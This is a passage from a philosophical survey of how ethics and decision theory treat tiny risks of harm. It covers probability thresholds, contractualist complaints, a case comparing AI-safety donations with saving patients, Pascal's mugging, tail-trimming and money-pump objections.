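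Changing the value placed on a death does not remove the need for a threshold. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines a doctor with three medicines for an otherwise fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another 1%, and the last a minute chance. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is also infinitely bad, so the three medicines rank equally. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that even an act that is certain to kill would then rank no worse than one that probably won't.

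On a better model, we compare acts by their chance of causing death and consider other effects only to break ties. This leads to the right choice of medicine. But it also implies that it is wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills if there is a one-in-10-million chance that the drive will kill somebody. Martin Smith therefore considers ignoring risks below a threshold such as one in 5 million, which would make the drive permissible.

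He also shows that this solution is unstable because its verdict depends on how outcomes are counted. If one of 10 million identical headache pills is poisoned, handing a friend one of them carries a one-in-10-million risk of death, which the threshold allows. If ten are poisoned, the risk is one in a million, which is too high. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, there are ten risks of one in 10 million, all small enough to ignore. Barrington finds the same fault in the case of a missile test, which a threshold forbids or allows depending on whether a stray missile would hit one building or either of two.

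### Two permitted shots

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a different objection to thresholds. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody is sure whether he is doing it on purpose. They assume that absolutism permits killing a would-be murderer but never an innocent person, though Huemer remarks that many absolutists would not apply this prohibition to someone who threatens others by accident.

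Let the threshold be a 5% chance that the skier is innocent, and suppose the evidence puts this chance at 4%. The threshold view then permits the shot. Now add another skier on a separate slope, above ten other people, who also has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting him is permissible too, whatever happens on the other slope. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

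1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%

which is above the threshold. The view permits each shot and forbids the pair, although neither shot affects the case for the other.

This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If someone may do A whether or not she does B, and may do B whether or not she does A, then she may do both. The principle needs the "whether or not" clauses because some acts interfere with each other. For example, cutting either the red wire or the blue one might defuse a bomb, but cutting both might set it off. The acts in the skiers case don't interfere with each other in this way.

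The paradox arises because the threshold view does not specify whether the threshold applies to a single act, a series of acts, a policy, or what a group does together. An absolutist could apply it to the whole series and say that the second shot becomes wrong once someone has fired the first.

Huemer objects that this would close the criminal courts. Suppose the threshold is again 5%, and courts convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is below one in 20,000, a thousandth of the threshold. If the chance in each case is just under that limit, a million convictions will include about 50 innocent people, and practically certainly at least one. An absolutist who considers the combined risk of all the convictions must therefore condemn even these very careful courts. Considering only each juror's own convictions leads to a different absurdity. A juror who had already convicted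 someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure of guilt in her next trial, while a first-time juror in the same trial would need to be only 95% sure.

*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty: A Reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer, and Enoch 2008) has a more promising answer. The paradox disappears if the prohibition on killing is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 4% risk of being shot while innocent, but nobody bears the combined 7.8% risk.

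This works for the skiers, but it has the same weakness as the cut-offs for individual cancer risk, which do not depend on how many people are exposed. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in more than one way, each of which would save many times more lives than it ended. The soldier could shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the threshold is 10%, the individual test absolutely forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of the city, because each resident of the ten cities runs a risk of only 10%.

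### The bomb and the rare mutation

Adler argues that a threshold does not belong in a prohibition on killing, even for a single act with a single victim. Suppose causing a death were wrong only if the act had more than a tiny chance of doing so. In Adler's counterexample, someone plays Russian roulette on another person for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-10-million chance of exploding. The bomb explodes and kills the victim. The risk was a tenth of the EPA's usual cut-off, yet the victim was surely wronged.

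A defender could apply the threshold only to people who did not intend to impose a risk. It would then cover driving to work, which has a purpose besides endangering pedestrians, but not the game with the bomb, which has no other purpose. Adler tests this proposal with the case of a chemical that harms only people with a very rare genetic mutation. One form makes carriers die early. Another does too, but dramatically improves their health while they live. A polluter exposes someone who turns out to have the mutation, and that person dies.

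It seems to matter a great deal which form the polluter released. A probability threshold implies that he did nothing wrong in either case, because the mutation is so rare that the chance of killing the man was below the threshold. Someone might excuse the polluter if he released the form with the health benefits, whereas releasing the other form killed the man without benefiting him. Adler concludes that the benefits of risky acts such as driving excuse them, and that a low probability of harm is a poor substitute for those benefits.

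A threshold can also be too strict. Adler estimates that his driving has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian and himself. He would therefore have to stop driving under a rule that forbids any act with at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death that the act's benefits do not justify. The same rule would permit the game with the bomb.

Some philosophers look for a threshold in the risks that people ordinarily impose on one another. If all drivers endanger each other about equally, perhaps being allowed to impose this risk compensates each of them for bearing it, and only someone who exceeds the normal level wrongs the others. Adler replies that drivers are compensated by the benefits of driving, not by being allowed to endanger others. If a dangerous custom exposed everyone to the same risk but did nobody enough good to outweigh it, the equality would not justify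 the custom.

### Any risk infringes a right

The alternative that Adler considers is McCarthy's view, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. This would not prohibit all traffic, because McCarthy does not think rights are absolute. For example, someone who suddenly needs a little of a drug to save his life may take it from a neighbour who is away on holiday. He then owes her compensation, which suggests that he infringed her right even though he did nothing wrong.

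On McCarthy's view, infringing a right is permissible if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. The burden of a risk is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A tiny risk therefore needs little justification, and the pleasure of a Sunday drive may be enough.

Adler shows how this could work for a regulator. A factory can use a polluting process or a cleaner, more expensive one. The polluting process causes ten more expected deaths a year, which come to $60 million at $6 million a life, and saves $70 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would allow it. For a believer in rights, the benefits have to exceed the expected deaths by some multiple *m*, which is greater than one:

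benefit > *m* × expected deaths × value of a life

| Process | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths a year | Value of the deaths | Yearly saving | Saving ÷ value of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.17 |
| A hundredth of the risk | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $600,000 | $70 million | 117 |
| A hundredth of the risk and of the saving | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $600,000 | $700,000 | 1.17 |

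Adler assumes that *m* is between 1.17 and 117, which makes the original process wrong. The process becomes permissible if the risk falls to a hundredth and the saving stays the same. If the saving also falls to a hundredth, the process is wrong again, even though nobody's risk is above one in a million. A threshold on individual risk would treat the last two cases alike, because the risk is the same in both. McCarthy's rule has the same form as the disproportionate-cost reading of negligence law.

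McCarthy also compares his view with one on which people have a right only against high risks. In his example, a polluter can dump a poisonous chemical in a pond, which gives his neighbour a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million risk each. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, only using the pond infringes a right. But using the river is expected to kill one person, which is 100,000 times the expected deaths from using the pond. On McCarthy's view, using the river infringes a million people's rights. He admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights add up, so he doesn't regard the case as decisive.

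Russian roulette is harder for his view to explain. Driving past Jones's house for pleasure may expose him to the same one-in-a-million risk of death as firing a million-chamber gun at him with one bullet in it. If the driver and the gunman enjoy themselves equally, the good and the burden are the same, yet many people would say only the drive is permissible. McCarthy suggests that the difference is intention, because the gunman means to put Jones at risk while the driver merely foresees it.

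Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that intention can't explain this. A man with a broken toaster might agree to play low-risk roulette on his neighbour because someone has offered him a slice of toast for it. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but he acts almost as badly as if he did. Someone else might switch on his own toaster just to expose his neighbour to the minute risk of a fire. That is malicious, but the neighbour couldn't reasonably knock him out to prevent it. Martin Smith also worries that McCarthy's view devalues rights if a desire for toast can outweigh one.

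He proposes a threshold on how abnormal the harm would be. If the gun kills Jones, his death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a toaster kills a neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as faulty wiring. The gunman therefore infringes a right however many chambers there are, and the man making toast does not. This fits both cases, but it seems too lenient about operating a machine that breaks down one time in 100 and kills a bystander, since the breakdown would also need explaining. Martin Smith notes that people could have a right against high probabilities of harm as well as one against harms that would be normal. The additional right would cover the machine case, but it would bring back a probability threshold.

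McCarthy allows that some burdens may be so great that no amount of good could justify them. If certain death is one of them but a one-in-a-million risk of death is not, the good required to justify a risk of death must become infinite at some probability. If it does so below certainty, there is a threshold, though probably a high one. If it does so only at certainty, enough good could justify an act that was 99.9% likely to kill. Huemer avoids this choice by giving up infinite weights. If the reason against an act that is certain to kill has a large finite weight *W*, the reason against an act that kills with probability *p* has weight *pW*.

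### Complaints one at a time

Some philosophers accept that risks need to be justified but refuse to add up the interests of different people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates their position with a driverless train that is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers slightly late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. No one suffers the sum of all the delays, so the man's complaint is weighed only against each passenger's complaint separately.

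Contractualism gives this idea a theoretical basis. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principles that permitted it, and we judge what is reasonable by comparing individuals' objections one by one. Other contractualists imagine self-interested people choosing under uncertainty. In one version, associated with John Rawls, they choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Adler points out that this rule counts every possible disaster, however improbable, so it is not a de minimis rule. It can also disregard large differences in probability. If one policy gives someone a 1% chance of a short, painful life and another a 51% chance of the same life, the rule ranks them equally. Adler leaves open whether Scanlon's more altruistic contractors would want a threshold.

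When a contractualist compares complaints, the time at which she measures them matters a great deal. For example, a new flight path might save travellers an hour but pass over a remote island, giving its only inhabitant a one-in-10-million chance of being killed by a falling plane.

Under an ex post view, the strength of a complaint depends on how things might turn out and, in the view's simplest form, reflects the full harm. The islander's complaint against the flight path is then about being killed, which outweighs any traveller's complaint about losing an hour. Under an ex ante view, the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects beforehand, so the harm is discounted by its probability. At $6 million a life, the islander's complaint is worth 60 cents, less than the value of saving a traveller an hour. The flight path is therefore permissible on the ex ante view, without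 any need for a de minimis threshold.

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon resists this kind of discounting. He treats probability as an indication of how much care someone has to take to avoid causing harm, not as a reason to reduce the complaint of the person harmed. On this view, the airline may fly over the island if it maintains its planes properly and trains its pilots. That is close to how lawyers think about negligence, but it leaves open how much maintenance is enough. If the islander's complaint keeps its full strength, it seems to outweigh the cost to each traveller of one more inspection, however many the airline has already done.

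Critics of ex post contractualism, including Elizabeth Ashford in *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003) and Barbara Fried in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2012), think it would make ordinary risky activities far too hard to justify. Fried argues that contractualists who avoid this result tend to go back to adding up benefits under another name.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Its main attraction is that it permits policies that are in everyone's interest before the outcomes are known. Suppose a million children are exposed to a deadly disease. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of dying. If the second vaccine is the better prospect for every child, their parents would all choose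 it, and it seems strange to say that using it wrongs any of the children. Yet about 1,000 children will die, and an ex post view that counts their deaths in full would require the vaccine that causes the limp.

An ex ante view can, however, give too little weight to the number of people at risk. The food additive discussed earlier gives 340 million people a 0.9-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer, and each person's complaint is worth $5.40. If replacing the additive would cost one factory owner $100 and nobody else anything, the owner has the strongest complaint, so the additive stays, though it will kill about 306 people. Frick accepts that ex ante contractualism has implications of this kind, but he thinks that it describes only part of morality and that other considerations can override it.

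### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Emma Curran applies these views to AI risk. Her target is longtermism, which holds that people have compelling moral reasons to improve the very far future because so many people may live in it. (She cites a "very conservative" estimate of at least 100 trillion.) In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for an operation that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering an AI catastrophe that kills them all, and his donation would cut that chance to five in 10 million. On average, the research saves

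100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives

which is five times as many as the operation.

On the ex ante view, each patient can complain of almost certain death, while each member of the public can complain only of an extra five-in-10-million risk. Anyone who compares complaints one at a time must therefore choose the patients.

Many opponents of aggregation allow some adding up, so that saving ten people from quadriplegia may outweigh saving one person from death. They count a weaker complaint only if it is strong enough to be *relevant* to the stronger one. Curran takes from Alex Voorhoeve's work the test that a harm is relevant to someone else's death only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer it to save the other's life. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but he would clearly be wrong not to cross.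 So a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a child's probable death, and the 100 million complaints don't count.

The ex post view would be more favourable to the research if each person ran a separate risk. About 100 people would die without the donation and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the patients that he had saved 50 others. But an AI catastrophe kills either everyone in the example or no one, and the chance that the donation prevents any deaths is five in 10 million. Curran discounts ex post complaints by the difference the donation makes, which leaves 100 million very weak complaints against ten strong ones. She concludes that both views oblige Arthur to help the patients. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* likewise argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

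Curran's argument depends on incremental probability, not simple probability. She argues that the complaints are weak because the reduction in risk is small, so the comparison would be nearly the same if the initial risk were 20% and Arthur could lower it by five in 10 million. She allows two exceptions. People who face a large risk may be so badly off that even a small improvement in their prospects deserves extra weight, and a few interventions, such as leaving money in trust, may affect the future with high probability.

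Another reply is to test the complaints for relevance before discounting them. Both sides are then complaining about death, so all the complaints count. Discounting and adding them gives 50 lives against ten, which favours the research. Curran objects that the same procedure would forbid the flight path over the island, because a traveller's inconvenience is not relevant to the islander's undiscounted death. This objection is strong, but it doesn't make her own procedure easier to accept.

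The difficulty appears when we change how the risk is grouped. Suppose the disaster strikes groups of 100 people, each group independently with a one-in-a-million chance. The donation then raises the chance that nobody in the country dies from about 37% to 61%. If the disaster strikes towns of 10,000, the donation raises that chance from 99.0% to 99.5%. In both cases it saves 50 lives on average, just as when the disaster strikes the whole country at once. As the groups get larger, more people have complaints, but each complaint is weaker. At some size the complaints become too weak to be relevant to the patients' deaths, and they all stop counting at once. The relevance test therefore acts as a probability threshold, although its level depends on how strong the competing complaints are.

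Curran thinks the difference between separate and shared risks is less odd than it looks, because an average of 50 lives is not something Arthur can expect to happen. But she recognises that her argument would count against much of what people now do to prepare for natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as a reason to let benefits add up after all. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both support saving the man on the railway line and permit people to work on catastrophic risks.

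Her argument concerns a choice between the research and ten dying patients, so it does not show that Arthur may ignore the catastrophe when the alternative is to keep his money. At Adler's figure, the reduction in risk is worth $3 to each of the 100 million people. If the donation cost Arthur $4 and we compared complaints strictly one at a time, his would be the strongest, and he could keep the money even though donating it would save 50 lives on average. A theory that adds up relevant complaints would almost certainly require him to pay, since $3 is close to $4. It might not require him to pay $4,000, because $3 may be too little to be relevant to a loss of that size.

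## Rules for ignoring small probabilities and their defects

A theory that lets benefits add up without limit can justify large sacrifices for a tiny chance of a vast benefit. Some decision theorists find this absurd and have proposed rules for ignoring tiny probabilities. These rules cover rational choice in general, so a sound one would also settle which dangers a rescuer or a careful driver may ignore.

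### A coin game and a mugger

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds a dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4), and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would pay everything she owned to play once, though three games in four pay $4 or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed a version of the game in 1713, thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel replied that extra money matters less the more one has, which makes the expected benefit finite (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). But this reply fails if each extra unit of the prize is worth as much as the last. Barrington describes Bradley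 Monton's version, in which someone with 1,000 days to live stakes 999 of them on a game whose prizes are days of life and which stops after 999 tosses. The expected winnings equal the stake, but she has a seven-in-eight chance of ending up with fewer than ten days.

Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, uses a large but finite prize. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying, but whatever small probability he gives the promise, the stranger can raise the prize until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) replaces the promise with a threat to order a nuclear strike. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, and the war would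 kill several billion people, keeping the wallet would cause several deaths in expectation. Peter Baumann replies that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability should fall faster than the prize grows. That may be right about a stranger who claims power over a vast number of people, but Kosonen finds it less convincing when the stranger only promises to prolong the victim's own life.

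Serious research proposals can have the same structure. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers the chance that a theory underlying quantum theory would give major advantages in computing and machine learning. Its author thinks research programmes would be justified even if the right probabilities were a thousand times lower than his own, unless the proper response to Pascal's mugging is to scale down the expected impact greatly. He doesn't settle whether it is.

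People often defend maximising expected value by arguing that it almost certainly turns out best in the long run. Kosonen replies that this depends on which gambles a person faces. Someone who accepted a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble every day of her life would almost certainly lose every time.

### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen collects the thresholds that others have proposed. The last column below shows what the St Petersburg game would be worth to a player who ignored every length of game less probable than each threshold.

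| Proposer | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 will die within a day, which reasonable people ignore | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 will die within a day, which keeps nobody awake | $17 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | No single figure is right for everyone | $50 |

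Buffon and Condorcet justify their thresholds by what people worry about. But a man who ignored a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day for a year would have ignored a total risk of about 3.6%. And he may be unworried only because worrying would not help; he would presumably take a free tablet that removed the day's risk. Condorcet's figure is also an incremental probability, the difference between two men's risks, and it is not obvious why it should be a threshold for non-incremental ones.

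Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, within reason. This is fairly attractive for someone gambling with her own money, but much less so for a duty of care, because a driver could then owe pedestrians less care if he were unusually willing to ignore small risks of killing them.

Any exact figure looks arbitrary, since a chance just above one in 2 quadrillion is no more worth pursuing than a chance just below it. A natural reply, which Martin Peterson has suggested for de minimis risks, is that the threshold is vague. The line between foolish and sensible long shots is also vague, so a vague threshold may fit our judgments better than an exact one.

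### Three procedures

Before anyone can apply a threshold, they need to know what to compare with it. There are at least three options:

- To *drop improbable outcomes*, list the possible outcomes of an act and strike out each one whose probability is below the threshold. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculate the expected value.
- To *drop improbable states*, list the states that the world might be in, meaning the facts that the decision-maker cannot control and that determine what each act would lead to. Strike out the improbable states, scale up the rest, and compare all the acts across the states that remain.
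- To *trim the tails*, arrange an act's possible outcomes from worst to best. Remove the worst ones until the removed probability reaches the threshold, do the same from the best end, and calculate the expected value of what is left. Use the removed outcomes only to break ties.

Ignoring improbable outcomes and ignoring improbable states can give different answers. Suppose a machine has a 0.2% chance of killing its operator through an electrical fault and a 0.2% chance through a mechanical one, and the threshold is 0.3%. If "the operator dies" is one outcome, its probability is 0.4% and it counts. But the two faults are separate states, each below the threshold, so someone who ignores improbable states ignores both.

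Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, present tail-trimming as the most defensible of these rules, though they reject it too. One advantage is that it always leaves some outcomes to evaluate. A rule that drops every improbable outcome leaves none when all the outcomes are improbable, as in a lottery with a million different prizes. Martin Smith shows that this can happen with ordinary acts. Drilling into a wall might release any of millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete, each very unlikely.

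### The missile test

Barrington's missile test, mentioned earlier, shows how much the effect of ignoring small probabilities depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, which Barrington represents by treating such a killing as infinitely bad, and both ignore states with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and hitting a nearby building.

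| Commander | What a stray missile would hit | Probability of each state | Treatment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | A building with 100 people in it | 0.004 | Counted | Forbidden |
| Doris | A building with 99 people in it, or another with 101 | 0.002 and 0.002 | Both ignored | Permitted |

The rule permits Doris to fire her missile but forbids Boris to fire his, though the two tests are equally dangerous. There is also no limit to the total risk the rule could let Doris ignore. If her missile had a 90% chance of going astray and was equally likely to hit any of 450 buildings, each with a different number of people inside, each disaster would have a probability of 0.002, and she could ignore them all.

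Making the threshold vague does not help. If it lay somewhere between 0.0025 and 0.0035, Boris's risk would still be clearly above it and each of Doris's risks clearly below it.

Kosonen discusses another possible repair, which is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. This would work for Martin Smith's example of a wall that might contain blue or brown asbestos, since both are equally harmful. It doesn't help when outcomes differ in how bad they are, as they do if 101 deaths are worse than 99.

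A third repair is to lower the threshold when there are more possible outcomes, so that Doris's threshold would be half of Boris's. Barrington answers with another commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.003 chance of hitting a building. He may fire it. Now suppose he will also win one of 1,000 different prizes if the missile works. Each prize has a probability of just under 0.001, so he must lower his threshold below that figure to take account of any of them. But then the malfunction counts too, so adding a bonus for success has made a permitted test forbidden.

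Trimming the tails handles Boris and Doris much better. Removing the worst 0.003 from Boris's prospects leaves a 0.001 chance of 100 deaths. Doing the same to Doris's removes the whole chance of 101 deaths and half the chance of 99, leaving a 0.001 chance of 99 deaths. Both commanders therefore have to take account of a disaster. However, the rule cuts the risk to a quarter of its real size, and it would remove a risk of 0.003 entirely.

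### Differences below the threshold

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide up the possibilities, ignoring the improbable ones would create other problems. Barrington imagines a doctor who ignores risks below one in 500,000. One in 100 million doses of a vaccine is defective and will kill the patient. For fun, the doctor has dyed one dose pink with a chemical that makes it a hundred times more likely to kill, which raises its risk to one in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the rule permits her to inject either dose.

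She could lower her threshold to between the two risks. But suppose a new batch of vaccine arrives with a risk of one in a billion. To favour it over the original, she has to lower the threshold again, which leaves both the original and pink doses above it. If killing a patient is infinitely bad, those two then rank equally. The third vaccine has changed how the first two compare, which is hard to justify when nothing about them has changed.

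A better reply is to let the ignored risks break ties. The doctor must then choose the original dose over the pink one, because everything else is equal. But if the pink dose were a penny cheaper, there would be no tie to break, and the rule would favour the pink dose. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point that breaking ties helps when one option is at least as good as another in every respect, but not when it is *almost* as good in one respect and much better in the rest.

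The threshold also does not vary with the stakes, as the case of the missing hikers showed. In another of Barrington's examples, someone's car contains a device that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if she hits a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting one on the way to work is below the threshold, the rule allows her to drive this car as freely as a normal one, though it would surely be better for her to stay home.

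Ignoring a small probability can even make people turn down good bets. Suppose someone has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is home, which happens on one randomly chosen night a year. He ignores probabilities below one in 350, so he plays. A reliable billionaire then offers him a bet that pays $1 billion if the housemate is home and loses him a penny if not. The trumpeter turns it down because he treats the chance that the housemate is home as zero, and so expects to lose the penny.

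Barrington would keep only the kind of threshold that Huemer considers for absolutists, which rules out acts that are too likely to violate a duty. People should then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. Small risks keep their ordinary weight, so the doctor must use the safer vaccine and the trumpeter can take the bet. This rule seems a clear improvement for anyone who believes in absolute duties. However, it doesn't support the idea that duties lapse at low probabilities, because risks below its threshold still count.

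### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith also turns his abnormality test for rights into a rule for decisions. People who follow it ignore outcomes that would need too much special explanation and weigh the others by their ordinary probabilities.

This rule prevents people from ignoring a risk by splitting it into smaller ones. A wall is more likely to contain blue or brown asbestos than to contain blue, but "blue or brown" needs only as much explanation as whichever colour needs less. If asbestos of some kind is normal enough to count, at least one colour is too. Like the test for rights, the rule also makes people count the risk in Russian roulette, however many chambers the gun has.

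A rule that ignores abnormal outcomes can overlook small risks that add up to a much larger one. Martin Smith describes a damaged roof that rests on twenty supports and will fall if any of them fails. Each support has passed careful tests, so its failure would be abnormal, and the failure of at least one support would be no less abnormal. But if each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of falling. The rule could permit someone to move in without considering that chance. Smith leaves the problem open, but he points out that a rule that ignores improbable outcomes does no better, since one can list the twenty possible failures separately and ignore each one.

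Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to three further objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson. One is that the rule can permit an act that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Smith answers that ordinary expected value can break ties, but this reply faces the difficulty about the penny. Another is that the rule might let doctors ignore diseases that are abnormal but cheap to treat. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite had early-stage Lyme disease, that would need a special explanation, so a traveller in that position may book a holiday without considering the disease, but she has to consider it if she finds a bite.

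Their remaining objection was that the most extreme dangers may be the most abnormal, such as dangerously high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Martin Smith replies that knowing the average level is low would not make a high level abnormal, though a clean test result might. He accepts the general point that his rule can ignore very severe dangers, and he thinks it should. In an example he takes from Dylan Balfour, a shopper is choosing between two supermarkets. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car and thereby causing a nuclear war. If the shopper took this risk into account, it could outweigh the differences in price and distance.

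It would be odd to shop on that basis. But the shopper has only a story about how the war might start, and a similar story about the other route would cancel it, as with the dropped pencil. The example is less persuasive if she has excellent evidence of a one-in-a-million difference, because she should then take the other road if it is just as convenient. In any case, his rule only *permits* people to ignore abnormal dangers, so anyone who prefers to calculate ordinary expected value may do so.

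### One risk at a time or all together

Lundgren and Stefánsson had earlier posed a dilemma for any rule that ignores small risks. People must apply the rule either to each risk individually or to all risks together. If they apply it to each risk individually, they may ignore things that matter enormously, such as the certain death of a person.

One of Kosonen's cases shows how this can happen. Someone celebrates by shooting into the air in a crowd of a million people, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by the falling bullet. If everyone may ignore a risk of that size, the shot improves every person's prospects, even though the bullet is certain to hit someone.

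The shooter could instead apply the threshold to the total risk, but it isn't clear which risks count toward the total. They might include his other shots, the rest of his life, or everything else that endangers the same people. The more the total includes, the less likely it is to fall below any threshold, and the harder it is for an ordinary person to calculate.

Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren answered them in a short note. Aven and Seif could be right even if the dilemma is sound. A regulator can fix the unit in advance, for example as the total risk from one product to the whole population in one year. This would catch the equivalent of the celebratory shot without requiring anyone to survey every danger. But it justifies using the threshold only as a screen.

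### Paying to stand still

Philosophers often test a rule for choosing by asking whether someone who follows it would pay for something she could have had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a simple case. Someone who starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small sum to swap B for A, which leaves her with A again and less money.

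Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money because they violate two standard principles of expected utility theory. One is Continuity. Suppose X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. Continuity implies that a gamble between X and Z is better than Y if the chance of Z is small enough.

Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold can lose money through trades she willingly makes. If her threshold is one in 10,000, she values a lottery ticket with exactly that chance of winning $1 million at $100. If she instead holds an envelope that should contain this ticket but has a one-in-a-million chance of being empty, her chance of winning is slightly below the threshold, so she values the envelope at nothing and will sell it for $1. The buyer opens it and almost certainly finds the ticket. The seller then values the ticket at $100 again and buys it back for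 $90, so she has lost $89 and has the same ticket.

She could avoid this by looking ahead and refusing to sell. That may be why Kosonen puts more weight on a second principle, Independence, which requires that if X is better than Y, a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y when the alternative is the same in both cases. A lottery example from the thesis, with figures added, shows how looking ahead can cost money. Ticket B pays $50,000 for guessing at least five of seven numbers, a one-in-1,000 chance. Ticket A pays $100 million for guessing all seven, a one-in-100,000 chance. With a threshold of one in 10,000, B is worth $50 and A is worth nothing.

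Suppose she holds B and knows that if she gets five numbers right, someone will offer her A in exchange. At that point A would have a one-in-100 chance of winning $100 million, so she would accept. Because she can foresee this, her B ticket amounts to an A ticket, which she considers worthless, and she will pay, say, $20 to prevent the offer. But she could have kept B for nothing by declining the offer.

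She could escape by planning to keep B and sticking to that plan, but that would mean refusing a swap that her own rule favours. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), Kosonen considers several such escapes and still concludes that this money pump makes ignoring small probabilities implausible. Trimming the tails doesn't avoid it, because the trimmed rule ranks the two tickets the same way.

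Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and nobody thinks that all of those outcomes should be ignored, so a defender of thresholds needs a procedure for deciding which ones to keep. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure will either lead to fanatical choices as bad as those the threshold was supposed to prevent, or produce circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

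Tail trimming can still lead to fanatical choices. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the rule trims away a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a huge number of people. But if someone can raise that chance by one in a million, the rule counts the extra one in a million. If the number of people is large enough, the rule then favours giving up any fixed good for the increase. A limit on simple probabilities therefore does not restrain choices about very small incremental ones.

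### The devil's offers

Doing without thresholds also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas begin with someone on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

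| Exchanges accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 9,205 | 10⁹²⁰⁵ | Just above 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange seems an improvement, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good that is certain, such as one more year of life.
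2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the size of a good can always make up for a slight decrease in its probability. There is then an improved offer with a slightly lower probability, then another, and so on.
3. A finite number of slight decreases can bring the probability down from one to any level above zero.
4. If each offer is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last offer is better than the first. (Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.)

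The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It is the view that for any certain good, a minute chance of some large enough finite good is better. The only ways to avoid it are to reject the second step, a position they call timidity, or to give up transitivity.

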